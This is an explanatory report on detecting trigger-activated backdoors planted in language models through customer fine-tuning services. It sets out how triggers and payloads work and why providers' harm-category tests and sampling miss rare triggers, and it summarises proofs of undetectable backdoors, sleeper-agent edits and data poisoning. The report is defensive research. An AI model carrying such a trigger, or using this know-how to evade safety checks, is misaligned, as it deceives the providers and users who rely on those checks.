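# Detecting trigger-activated behaviors implanted during customer fine-tuning

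## Hidden triggers in fine-tuned models and in chips

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has trained the model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs, the model answers as it should. Someone can put a backdoor into a commercial model through fine-tuning, the further training that several AI companies sell to their customers. Testing the model by asking it questions can miss the backdoor, because the questions will probably not contain the trigger. Engineers who test computer chips have worked on a similar problem for about two decades, since a malicious circuit can also stay inactive until a rare condition triggers it.

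### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. The provider first trains a base model by adjusting the weights. Fine-tuning then adjusts them again on a much smaller set of examples, each typically a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants.

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. The customer writes examples into a file, uploads it, picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI does the training, which takes minutes or hours, and returns a model ID that the customer's software uses to call the fine-tuned model over the internet. The file must hold at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. Microsoft sells a similar service on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*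 says customers can train OpenAI models there, as well as some open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the same kind of training for Google's own models.

Fine-tuning is supposed to change how a model behaves. Microsoft's sample file, for example, trains a chatbot to give correct facts in a sarcastic tone. A difference between the base model and the customer's version is therefore no evidence of wrongdoing, and a check for backdoors must distinguish an unwanted change from the many changes the customer intended.

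OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never run one, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting them from all other customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by the independent researcher Khilar (2026), gives a harmless example. An experimenter fine-tunes a small model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds "I think the answer is Quito", the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the experimenter puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to match the user's guess.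 After training, the model still answers Lima when the phrase is absent, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong guess is the payload.

Khilar measures such a model in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model follows the wrong guess, and it is close to 1 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model gets right, about 0.88 in these experiments. A well-hidden backdoor doesn't change clean accuracy, so an owner who measured only that would not notice the backdoor.

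*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) puts the same idea formally. Write x for the input, y for the answer, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. A model with a backdoor then follows one of two rules:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the model's baseline behavior and pᵗ is the behavior the attacker wants. Both are probability distributions, so the payload can be a fixed sentence or a general way of answering, such as writing insecure code. If a test's prompts never contain T, all of its answers come from pᵇ, no matter how many it collects. Real models don't follow the formula exactly. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored models, it reported that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too.

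A backdoor, as the term is used here, is in a model's weights, so there is no malicious program to find. Attackers can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files, so that loading the model runs their program, but that is a separate problem, and conventional malware scanners are the first defense against it. Some harmful fine-tunes don't need a trigger. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave quite generally. The paper's test set includes one model of that kind and another in which the insecure code appears only after a trigger.

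### Who implants a backdoor, and who can look for it

The customer may implant the hidden behavior on purpose. Egler and colleagues study a scenario in which the customer uploads a dataset, receives the fine-tuned model and uses it to get harmful help that the provider's safety training would otherwise have blocked. The harm falls on whoever the customer then attacks and on the provider, whose model was used. A dishonest customer could also build a product on the model and hide the behavior from its users.

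The customer may instead be honest, and someone else may have tampered with the data. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting examples from historical records, experts and logs, and anyone who can write to one of those sources can add their own examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* mentions a related attack, in which someone plants text in web documents that a developer may later train on. In these cases the customer is a victim along with the product's users. An honest customer can help by explaining what the model is for and where each batch of examples came from, while a dishonest one knows the trigger and has good reason to hide it.

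The provider is in the best position to investigate. Egler and colleagues assume that the defender has the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model, and that the base model is harmless. The last assumption is reasonable for a provider's own model, but weaker when the customer starts from weights that a third party published, which could already contain a backdoor.

A provider may have the technical means to inspect everything and still keep little for a later investigation. On Foundry, for example, Microsoft stores uploaded training data in the customer's own part of its cloud, where the customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft also runs a safety evaluation on the fine-tuned model, but the service logs only whether the model is deployable.

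The customer knows the training data and can query the model, but generally does not see the weights. *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that customers of one Microsoft service cannot download the fine-tuned model. An outside user of the customer's product sees only the model's answers. These differences in access limit which methods each party can use. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so someone who can reach the model only over the internet cannot use it.

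### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry that usually stays dormant until a rare condition occurs. Chip engineers also use the terms "trigger" and "payload". The trigger may be a particular input pattern, an internal state of the circuit, a counter reaching a set value or a sensor reading. The payload may leak a cryptographic key, disable a function or destroy the chip.

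The worry arises because several companies contribute to a chip. A designer often buys ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, adds its own, and sends the finished layout to a foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, which may be in another country. A supplier could hide something in a block, an employee could alter the design, or someone at the foundry could alter the layout, so designers cannot be certain that the chip they get back matches their design. Foundries also worry, because their business depends on customers' trust and a design may contain a trojan before it reaches them. Buyers, including armed forces, banks and power companies, have the least information, because they receive a sealed part and perhaps a data sheet.

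Factory tests do not rule out a trojan in a chip. They are designed to find manufacturing faults, which occur in random places, whereas someone who plants a trojan chooses its location and trigger so that the tests will miss it.

Fine-tuning closely parallels chip manufacturing, but the roles differ. A chip's designer often distrusts the manufacturer, whereas in fine-tuning the provider is the manufacturer and distrusts the customer or the customer's data. The provider can copy the model exactly, run it as often as its computing budget allows and read every weight, while a chip tester has to cut open the package and grind away the layers to inspect a chip thoroughly. But the chip tester has a design that specifies the correct output for each input, which is a large advantage because nobody has such a specification for a language model.

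### Measuring how well a check works

Suppose a check gives each of six models a suspicion score. The three models with backdoors score 9, 6 and 4, and the three clean models score 7, 3 and 2. If the examiner flags every model that scores 6 or more, two of the three backdoored models are caught, a detection rate of 67%, but one of the three clean models is also flagged, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 33%.

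AUROC summarizes a check's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The six models form nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect check would give 1.

A provider most needs to know how many malicious jobs a detector catches at a low false positive rate, and AUROC alone doesn't show this. Egler and colleagues had an AI agent audit fine-tuning jobs and score each one's risk from 0 to 10. When the agent could read only the training data, its AUROC was 0.849, and it caught 23.1% of the malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate. When it could also question the models and run a standard set of harmful requests, its AUROC was unchanged, but it caught 35.6%. The best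 version at that false positive rate caught 56.2%, with a lower AUROC of 0.811. These figures cover eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning, most of which are not backdoors in the strict sense. The false positive rates come from 100 audits of five benign models, so 1% is one false alarm.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If a provider trained 10,000 models for customers and 10 of them were malicious, a check with a detection rate of 56% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 6 of the 10 and also flag about 100 honest customers. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct. The number of malicious jobs is invented, and as far as is known, no provider's true figure is public. But if backdoors are rare, whether a check is usable depends largely on its false positive rate.

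### Documented cases outside research

For models, the public examples are mostly demonstrations. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported that a cybersecurity researcher had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. In November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how researchers could turn a capable model that carries out tasks with software tools into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The research also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits. Both attacks involve direct access to the weights, which a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service does not normally have. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the customer's situation and discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models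 can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

One reported case outside the laboratory appears to have been accidental. My Privacy Blog's *Three Clues Your LLM May Be Poisoned* reports that users of xAI's Grok 4 found a phrase that switched off the model's safeguards. It says the likely cause was that people had posted many attempts at such tricks on X, and these posts then entered the training data. The blog's authorship is unknown, so this is weak evidence, and the case involves neither a deliberate backdoor nor a customer's fine-tuning. None of these examples is a confirmed case of a customer planting a backdoor through a provider's service. We can infer little from this about how often it happens, because a working backdoor does not disturb ordinary use and companies need not publish what they find.

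The best-known allegations about chips remain in dispute. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a chip sold partly for military use, and its maker denied having designed any feature for bypassing the user's security. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and Bloomberg did not produce a specimen. Even if the story was accurate, it concerned extra parts on a board, not altered circuitry inside a chip. Researchers in both fields therefore work mostly with specimens that they or their colleagues have built. Published detection rates describe those specimens, and it is uncertain how well they would hold for a real attacker's work.

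### The question, and two approaches from chip security

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a provider may run a harm-category test, which sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and scores its answers. Can this test catch a backdoor if none of the requests contains the trigger?

Chip engineers look for trojans in two ways. They generate inputs that push a circuit into the rare states on which a trigger might depend, hoping to set off the trojan during testing. They also measure physical properties such as power use and signal timing, which extra circuitry can affect even while dormant. Researchers have taken both approaches with models too. Some methods search for an input that sets off the backdoor, while others examine the model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

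## What providers say they check before release

According to their documentation, OpenAI and Microsoft test customers' fine-tuned models for harmful answers before release. These tests are best suited to catching fine-tuning that broadly weakens a model's safety training. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, summarized one such case in a January 2024 policy brief. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on ten examples for less than $0.20. The resulting models complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech. A set of harmful requests can expose a model damaged in this way because it misbehaves whenever someone asks it for something harmful, but a backdoored model may answer the same requests just as its base model would.

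### OpenAI's check

After a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 categories. They are hate, hateful threats, threatening harassment, self-harm (two categories), sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, illicit acts, propaganda, advice, sensitive data and highly sensitive data.

Each category has a preset pass threshold. If too few evaluated examples in any category pass, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. The customer can then revise the training data and train again.

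Some definitions are specific. The illicit category covers instructions for committing illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". Four others are nearly circular. "Advice" is defined as advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and propaganda and the two kinds of sensitive data are defined the same way. One of the self-harm categories covers a speaker who says they intend to hurt themselves, which fits a user's message better than a model's answer. OpenAI may have reused categories it first wrote for screening text in general.

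The list also limits which payloads the test could detect. Researchers have trained models to write insecure code or to agree with a user's wrong guess when a trigger appears, and neither behavior clearly belongs in any of the 13 categories. Even if a test prompt contained the trigger, the scoring might pass the resulting answer.

*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer's complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, includes the log of a fine-tuning job on GPT-4.1 mini. After training, OpenAI's system began "evaluating model against our usage policies" and tried three times to run a test named "refusals_v3", which failed each time because of an internal error. The name suggests that the test checks whether the model refuses requests it should refuse. The system marked the job as failed, so in this case OpenAI did not release a model it had been unable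 to test. Other customers on the forum reported the same fault with data they considered harmless.

OpenAI's guide describes only the test of the finished model, but customers' error messages are good evidence that the company also screens training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quoted a message saying that OpenAI's moderation system had blocked the file, either because too many examples violated its usage policies or because the file attempted to create outputs that would. The customer had already run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing even at a very sensitive setting. OpenAI had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. Another customer, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, reported that OpenAI was rejecting data it had accepted in earlier jobs. Both customers wanted their jobs to go through, so their accounts do not establish that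 the files were harmless.

OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations on a held-back part of the training dataset. This works well for measuring whether the model has learned its task, but less well if someone has poisoned the dataset, because the held-back part may be poisoned too. In the earlier capital cities example, a held-back question might begin with "Quartz ledger:" and give Quito as the correct capital of Peru. A model that answered Quito would then score a point. To notice anything wrong, the customer would have to read the examples and not just the score.

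OpenAI is also retiring Evals, the platform it offered for such evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests were to become read-only on October 31, 2026, and the platform was to shut down on November 30. OpenAI directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

### Microsoft's two stages

Microsoft documents one check before training and another after it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first as an automatic screen of the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories.

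In the second stage, after training is complete, Microsoft's system simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures how often its answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft tests base models the same way, so the method was not designed specifically for customers' fine-tunes. The evaluation runs in a private workspace reserved for the customer and classifies the model as "deployable" or "not deployable".

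Microsoft doesn't say who or what conducts the simulated conversation. It does describe a related service that customers can use to test their own applications, in which one GPT-4o model writes prompts intended to provoke harmful output and a second labels the answers from very low to high risk. The automatic check may work in a similar way. Prompts written by a model can vary more than a fixed list, but a model used to elicit violent content is unlikely to put a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" before its question.

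The data screen has an advantage over a conversation with the finished model because a training file used to implant a backdoor normally contains both the trigger and the payload. If the payload were violent enough, the screen could reject the file, although the rejection message would mention violence and not a backdoor. Microsoft does not describe any search for a phrase that coincides with a change in the answers. Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent to read training data more broadly, which is a different check from scoring text for four kinds of harm.

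Content screening can also stop honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a failed job whose error message read "violence (70)". ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) Ayala's organization was building a text classifier and said the violent examples were essential to it. Microsoft had already approved the organization to change the content filters on its deployed models, but customers cannot change the thresholds for fine-tuning. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Microsoft's screen similarly rejected data for training GPT-4o, although OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged it. Either tool could have been wrong, but the same file can evidently pass one company's check for violence and fail another's.

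### Where customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI will soon have few new models to check, because it is winding down self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start jobs themselves. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and, on July 2, to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027.

Fine-tuned models retire along with their base models, and OpenAI has scheduled those based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model just before the January 6 deadline can use it on OpenAI's platform for little more than a week, because GPT-4.1 retires on January 14.

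Other providers still offer customer fine-tuning. Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as generally available for fine-tuning on Foundry, and offers GPT-5 to a limited group. It also offers fine-tuning in preview for the open-weight models Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. The older version of Foundry supports others, including several from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families. Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines also sell fine-tuning, and their checks may differ from OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

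Microsoft's account of its two stages is less current than this list and names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. The current fine-tuning guide shows that OpenAI models still undergo safety evaluations. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft provides a deployable copy of the partly trained model only after those evaluations are complete. It is less clear whether the open-weight models go through the same two stages, which matters because a third party's weights may already contain a backdoor.

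### What the documents leave out

The two companies explain when they test and what kinds of harm they look for, but they disclose much less of the information an outsider would need to judge the tests.

| Information | OpenAI's guide | Microsoft's safety-evaluation page |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 13, with short definitions | 4 |
| Test prompts | None given | None given |
| Number of prompts or answers | None given | None given |
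| Pass thresholds | Preset, no values | Preset, no values |
| Detection rate | None given | None given |
| False positive rate | None given | None given |
| Search for triggers | No mention | No mention |

The missing sample size makes a pass hard for customers to interpret, even when the model has no backdoor. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of the requests in some category. If the test sends 20 such requests, the chance that every answer is acceptable is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 requests, the chance is less than 1 in 25,000.

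The thresholds matter particularly for honest customers because OpenAI blocks a model that fails any one of 13 categories, so false positives add up. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each category, and the categories were independent, it would have about a 12% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.99¹³). OpenAI's actual rate could be much lower. The calculation shows only that a threshold that looks lenient for one category can still block many models overall.

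Providers have a good reason to keep their test prompts private, since publishing them would make the tests easier to evade. Publishing error rates would carry much less risk, because a company could report how many deliberately damaged models its test caught and how many harmless ones it blocked without revealing the prompts.

The documents are fairly strong evidence that the companies have committed to running these checks, and customers' logs and error messages confirm that the checks can stop a job. The documents provide almost no evidence of how well the checks work, which only experiments on models with known defects can measure. They also leave out some checks. OpenAI's guide omits the screening of training files, which plainly happens, so a company could also search for triggers without saying so.

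### Whether the providers look for triggers

Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's safety-evaluation page mentions triggers or backdoors. The closest thing to a published check for them applies to models in Microsoft's catalog rather than models fine-tuned by customers. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft scans some prominent catalog models for malware, backdoors and tampering. It gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that went through safety evaluations, security reviews and red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) before Microsoft added it. VPNCentral is a secondary source, and it notes that Microsoft does not claim to have removed all risk.

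DeepSeek R1 came to Microsoft from an outside developer, and thousands of companies might deploy it. A customer's fine-tune is made on Microsoft's own platform, often from a base model that Microsoft already trusts, and the customer may be its only user. For these reasons, Microsoft might understandably put more effort into checking R1. It has developed a scanner for backdoored models, which it announced earlier in 2026, but it has not said that it runs the scanner on customers' fine-tunes.

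## The odds of hitting a rare trigger, and what has been proved

A provider that never searches for triggers can still catch a backdoor by luck. This happens only if one of its test prompts contains the trigger and the answer to that prompt fails the scoring. The chance of this can be calculated with elementary probability. It is harder to determine whether a more thorough investigator could always find the backdoor, but researchers have proved several relevant theorems since 2022.

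### How many prompts a hit takes

Let p be the chance that a test prompt contains the trigger, and let n be the number of prompts. One prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a provider tests a model with 330 prompts, the size of a benchmark used in experiments discussed later, and the trigger appears in one prompt in a million. The chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger is 1 − 0.999999³³⁰, or about 0.033%. The provider would have to test about 3,000 such models to expect one hit.

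For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, the probability of missing it in all n prompts, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so n must be about 3/p. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million therefore requires about three million prompts.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance of a hit in 330 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance |
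|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 96% | about 300 |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 | 28% | about 3,000 |
| 1 prompt in 1,000,000 | 0.033% | about 3 million |

Srivastava (2026) gives the general formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. A tester needs about ln(1/η)/p prompts to keep the chance of missing the trigger below η, where p is the chance that a single prompt hits it. If one prompt in a thousand hits the trigger, the tester needs 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The first hit takes 1,000 prompts on average.

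By the same rule, if 330 prompts all miss, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/330, or 0.9%. Such a test would miss a trigger that appears in one prompt in 200 about 19% of the time.

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, so a provider that runs the same list of harmful requests twice has not effectively doubled n. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fine-tuned six open-weight models to print malicious strings when particular words appeared, and tried 20 ordinary prompts on each. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. When they fed each answer back to the model as its next input, for up to ten steps, the text drifted away from the original prompt and the share rose to 19.2%. Each model's training data covered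 eleven kinds of attack, so there were more triggers to hit than an ordinary attacker would plant. Still, the comparison suggests that varied inputs matter more than the number of queries.

The value of p also depends on where the prompts come from. Srivastava distinguishes the trigger's frequency during testing from its frequency in use, and gives the example of a self-driving car. The car may pass if the test data contain little snow, but a driver in a snowy region will encounter snow on nearly every trip. A harm-category test depends on how often the trigger appears among the harmful requests on the provider's list, which could be much more or less often than it appears in customers' everyday prompts.

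### Random phrases and ordinary text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The small model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152³, or about 119 trillion, possible three-token phrases. Suppose an attacker picks one of them at random and each test prompt tries one random phrase. Then p is about 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the tester needs about 356 trillion prompts for a 95% chance of a hit. At a thousand prompts per second, the test would last about 11,000 years. A prompt of 100 random tokens contains 98 overlapping three-token phrases, but the tester would still need more than three trillion such prompts.

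Real triggers are often easier to hit than this. People tend to choose meaningful words, while most random strings of tokens are gibberish. For example, the trigger for the capital cities backdoor, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long but consists of only two English words and a colon. Partial triggers often work too. If one of those tokens alone were enough to set off the backdoor, a tester trying random tokens one at a time would have a 95% chance of a hit after about 147,000 tries, which a provider could easily run.

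A trigger can be the meaning of an input rather than a fixed phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies such backdoors, including attacks in which the adversary poisons the training data so that the model gives certain answers whenever a prompt concerns a chosen topic. There may be thousands of ways to raise the topic, and any of them could set off the backdoor. The odds of hitting this kind of trigger therefore depend on how often the topic comes up in test prompts, not on the number of possible three-token phrases. If it comes up in one prompt in a thousand, about 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of a hit.

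An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor has to pick a trigger that ordinary users write, but an attacker who plans to type the trigger personally does not. The uniform calculation is therefore most accurate for a secret password and least accurate for a trigger meant to affect the public.

Even a common trigger can be absent from a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists dates, languages, tool permissions and multi-turn conversations among the conditions a trigger might involve, and notes that the test environment may not contain them. If none of the provider's prompts mentions a date, p is zero for a trigger that depends on the year 2027, even though that year is common in ordinary text, and sending more prompts of the same kind will never produce a hit. Similarly, a list of requests about weapons and self-harm might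 never mention the company or politician that a biased model was trained to favor.

### What the scoring has to notice

A test catches a backdoor only if a prompt hits the trigger, the payload falls into one of the categories the provider tests, and the scoring judges it harmful. If q is the chance that the scoring flags an answer containing the payload, each prompt catches the backdoor with probability pq instead of p. When the trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand and the scoring flags the payload one time in ten, a 95% chance of catching the backdoor takes about 30,000 prompts instead of 3,000. If q is zero, no number of prompts will catch it.

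Researchers have built models for which q would probably be zero. One of the test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers every question helpfully, but when the trigger is present it also adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. A harm-category test could include the trigger in every prompt and still flag nothing. The same model with a commercial or political payload would be more worrying, because it could add a slanted recommendation to otherwise good advice. Insecure code would probably pass too, because it doesn't clearly fit any of OpenAI's categories.

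Harm-category tests are better suited to a backdoor that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The test already supplies the harmful request, and a scorer can easily recognize a harmful answer. For such a backdoor, q may be close to 1, and the test lacks only the trigger.

Because of OpenAI's pass thresholds, even a recognized payload may not block the model. Suppose each of 330 prompts has a 1% chance of containing the trigger. The chance of at least one hit is 96%, but on average only three or four answers will be harmful, and about 99% will pass. If the threshold were 95%, a figure invented for this example, the provider would probably release the model despite having evidence of the backdoor in its own logs. The sampling formula therefore gives only an upper limit on the chance of detecting the backdoor. A threshold can make sense for measuring general harmfulness,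 where a few errors are normal, but it discards the isolated strange answer that would matter most in a search for backdoors.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

A tester could use earlier answers to choose each new prompt instead of drawing prompts at random. Srivastava proves that in the worst case this does not help much. There are families of models in which every new prompt has the same chance p of hitting the trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far, so n prompts hit it with probability at most np. The proof assumes that the model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. Models trained in ordinary ways may not meet this assumption, and Srivastava acknowledges that the result concerns worst-case constructions and does not show that typical models contain such behavior.

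The best-known results come from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this will miss odd behavior on rare inputs. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

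Their first theorem covers testers who can only query the model. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. If they do, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible input.

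In the second theorem, the tester has much more access, including the full weights and the training data, but still no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two ways of training networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. The proofs also need stronger assumptions, namely that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

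*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second theorem to a wider class of networks and to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the theorem's limit on computing power for the networks it studies, so no algorithm could detect the backdoor however long it ran. The 2026 paper also criticizes the 2024 construction as inefficient and its clean models as contrived, so the 2024 result may not describe the models companies sell.

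These theorems show that a provider receiving finished weights from someone it does not trust cannot rely on any test of the model or inspection of its weights to expose every possible backdoor. They do not imply that a particular backdoor in a particular model is hard to find.

### When a defender can succeed

The defender's task changes if it can wait until someone uses the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the full model and one specific input, and who must decide whether that input is the trigger. They define success through a game:

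1. The attacker chooses an original function, which answers yes or no to each input, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which.

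With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is max(½, 1 − c·d·ε), where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Large neural networks are very flexible, so d is large and ε must be very small to meet this condition.

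The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. It collects the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the defender flags the input. This works because the random samples rarely include the few inputs whose answers the backdoor changes. A rare trigger therefore makes this defender's job easier, even though it is hard to find by sampling prompts before release.

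The strategy in this proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove, under two assumptions, that no efficient defense works for the whole class of polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs. The assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that two with the same behavior become indistinguishable.

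Unlike this defender, a fine-tuning provider has no suspicious input to examine before release, so the positive results apply more naturally to monitoring a model in use. A real attacker also chooses the trigger, whereas in the game it is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues made the choice random because otherwise the attacker could win too easily. But a provider that runs the fine-tuning job can see the training process and its data, which the defender in the game cannot. Discussing AI systems more generally, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this access might be enough to find a trigger that would otherwise stay hidden.

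### Backdoors that enter through the data

In the story about the bank, the company that trains the model is the attacker and its customer is the victim. In fine-tuning through a provider's service, the customer is the attacker, but it sends only a file of examples and the provider runs the training. Khilar points out that the proofs of undetectability assume an adversary who constructs the weights. The customer has to implant the backdoor through ordinary training, which may leave traces that a careful construction would avoid.

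Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that backdoors installed by poisoning data would likely be detectable, because known statistical methods could find them. Experiments on image models are consistent with this. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that attackers who control a model's parameters can make backdoors that are harder to remove and detect than those made by attackers who only poison its data.

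Kaneko (2026) formalizes and proves this intuition in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Suppose the model learns this rule only through labels, so that each training example shows the payload if its input is a trigger and a normal answer otherwise. Training has then taught the model to tell triggers from other inputs, including inputs it has never seen. One can classify a new input by running the model and checking whether the payload appears. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a method for learning the rule from examples.

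A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution, can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. The attacker cannot install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. The conclusion holds even if the rule depends on a secret, because the secret also has to reach the model through the labels.

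Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and an easy rule decided which lists were triggers based on the value at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5. The defenders, who had the same number of examples, scored 0.85 to 0.93. Under a much harder rule that used all 16 numbers, both sides scored about 0.5 on new inputs. The attackers' models had partly memorized their training examples but had not learned the rule, so the backdoor failed.

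Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders' were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The triggers were designed to evade particular detectors, but they were no harder to learn once the defender had suitable examples.

Getting those examples is the main obstacle. A defender who has seen no triggered inputs gains little from knowing that the trigger rule can be learned. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red teaming or from an investigation after an incident. A fine-tuning provider has another source, because the customer's file contains every poisoned example. But the provider would still have to identify those examples, and by then it would have found the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger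 rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behavior.

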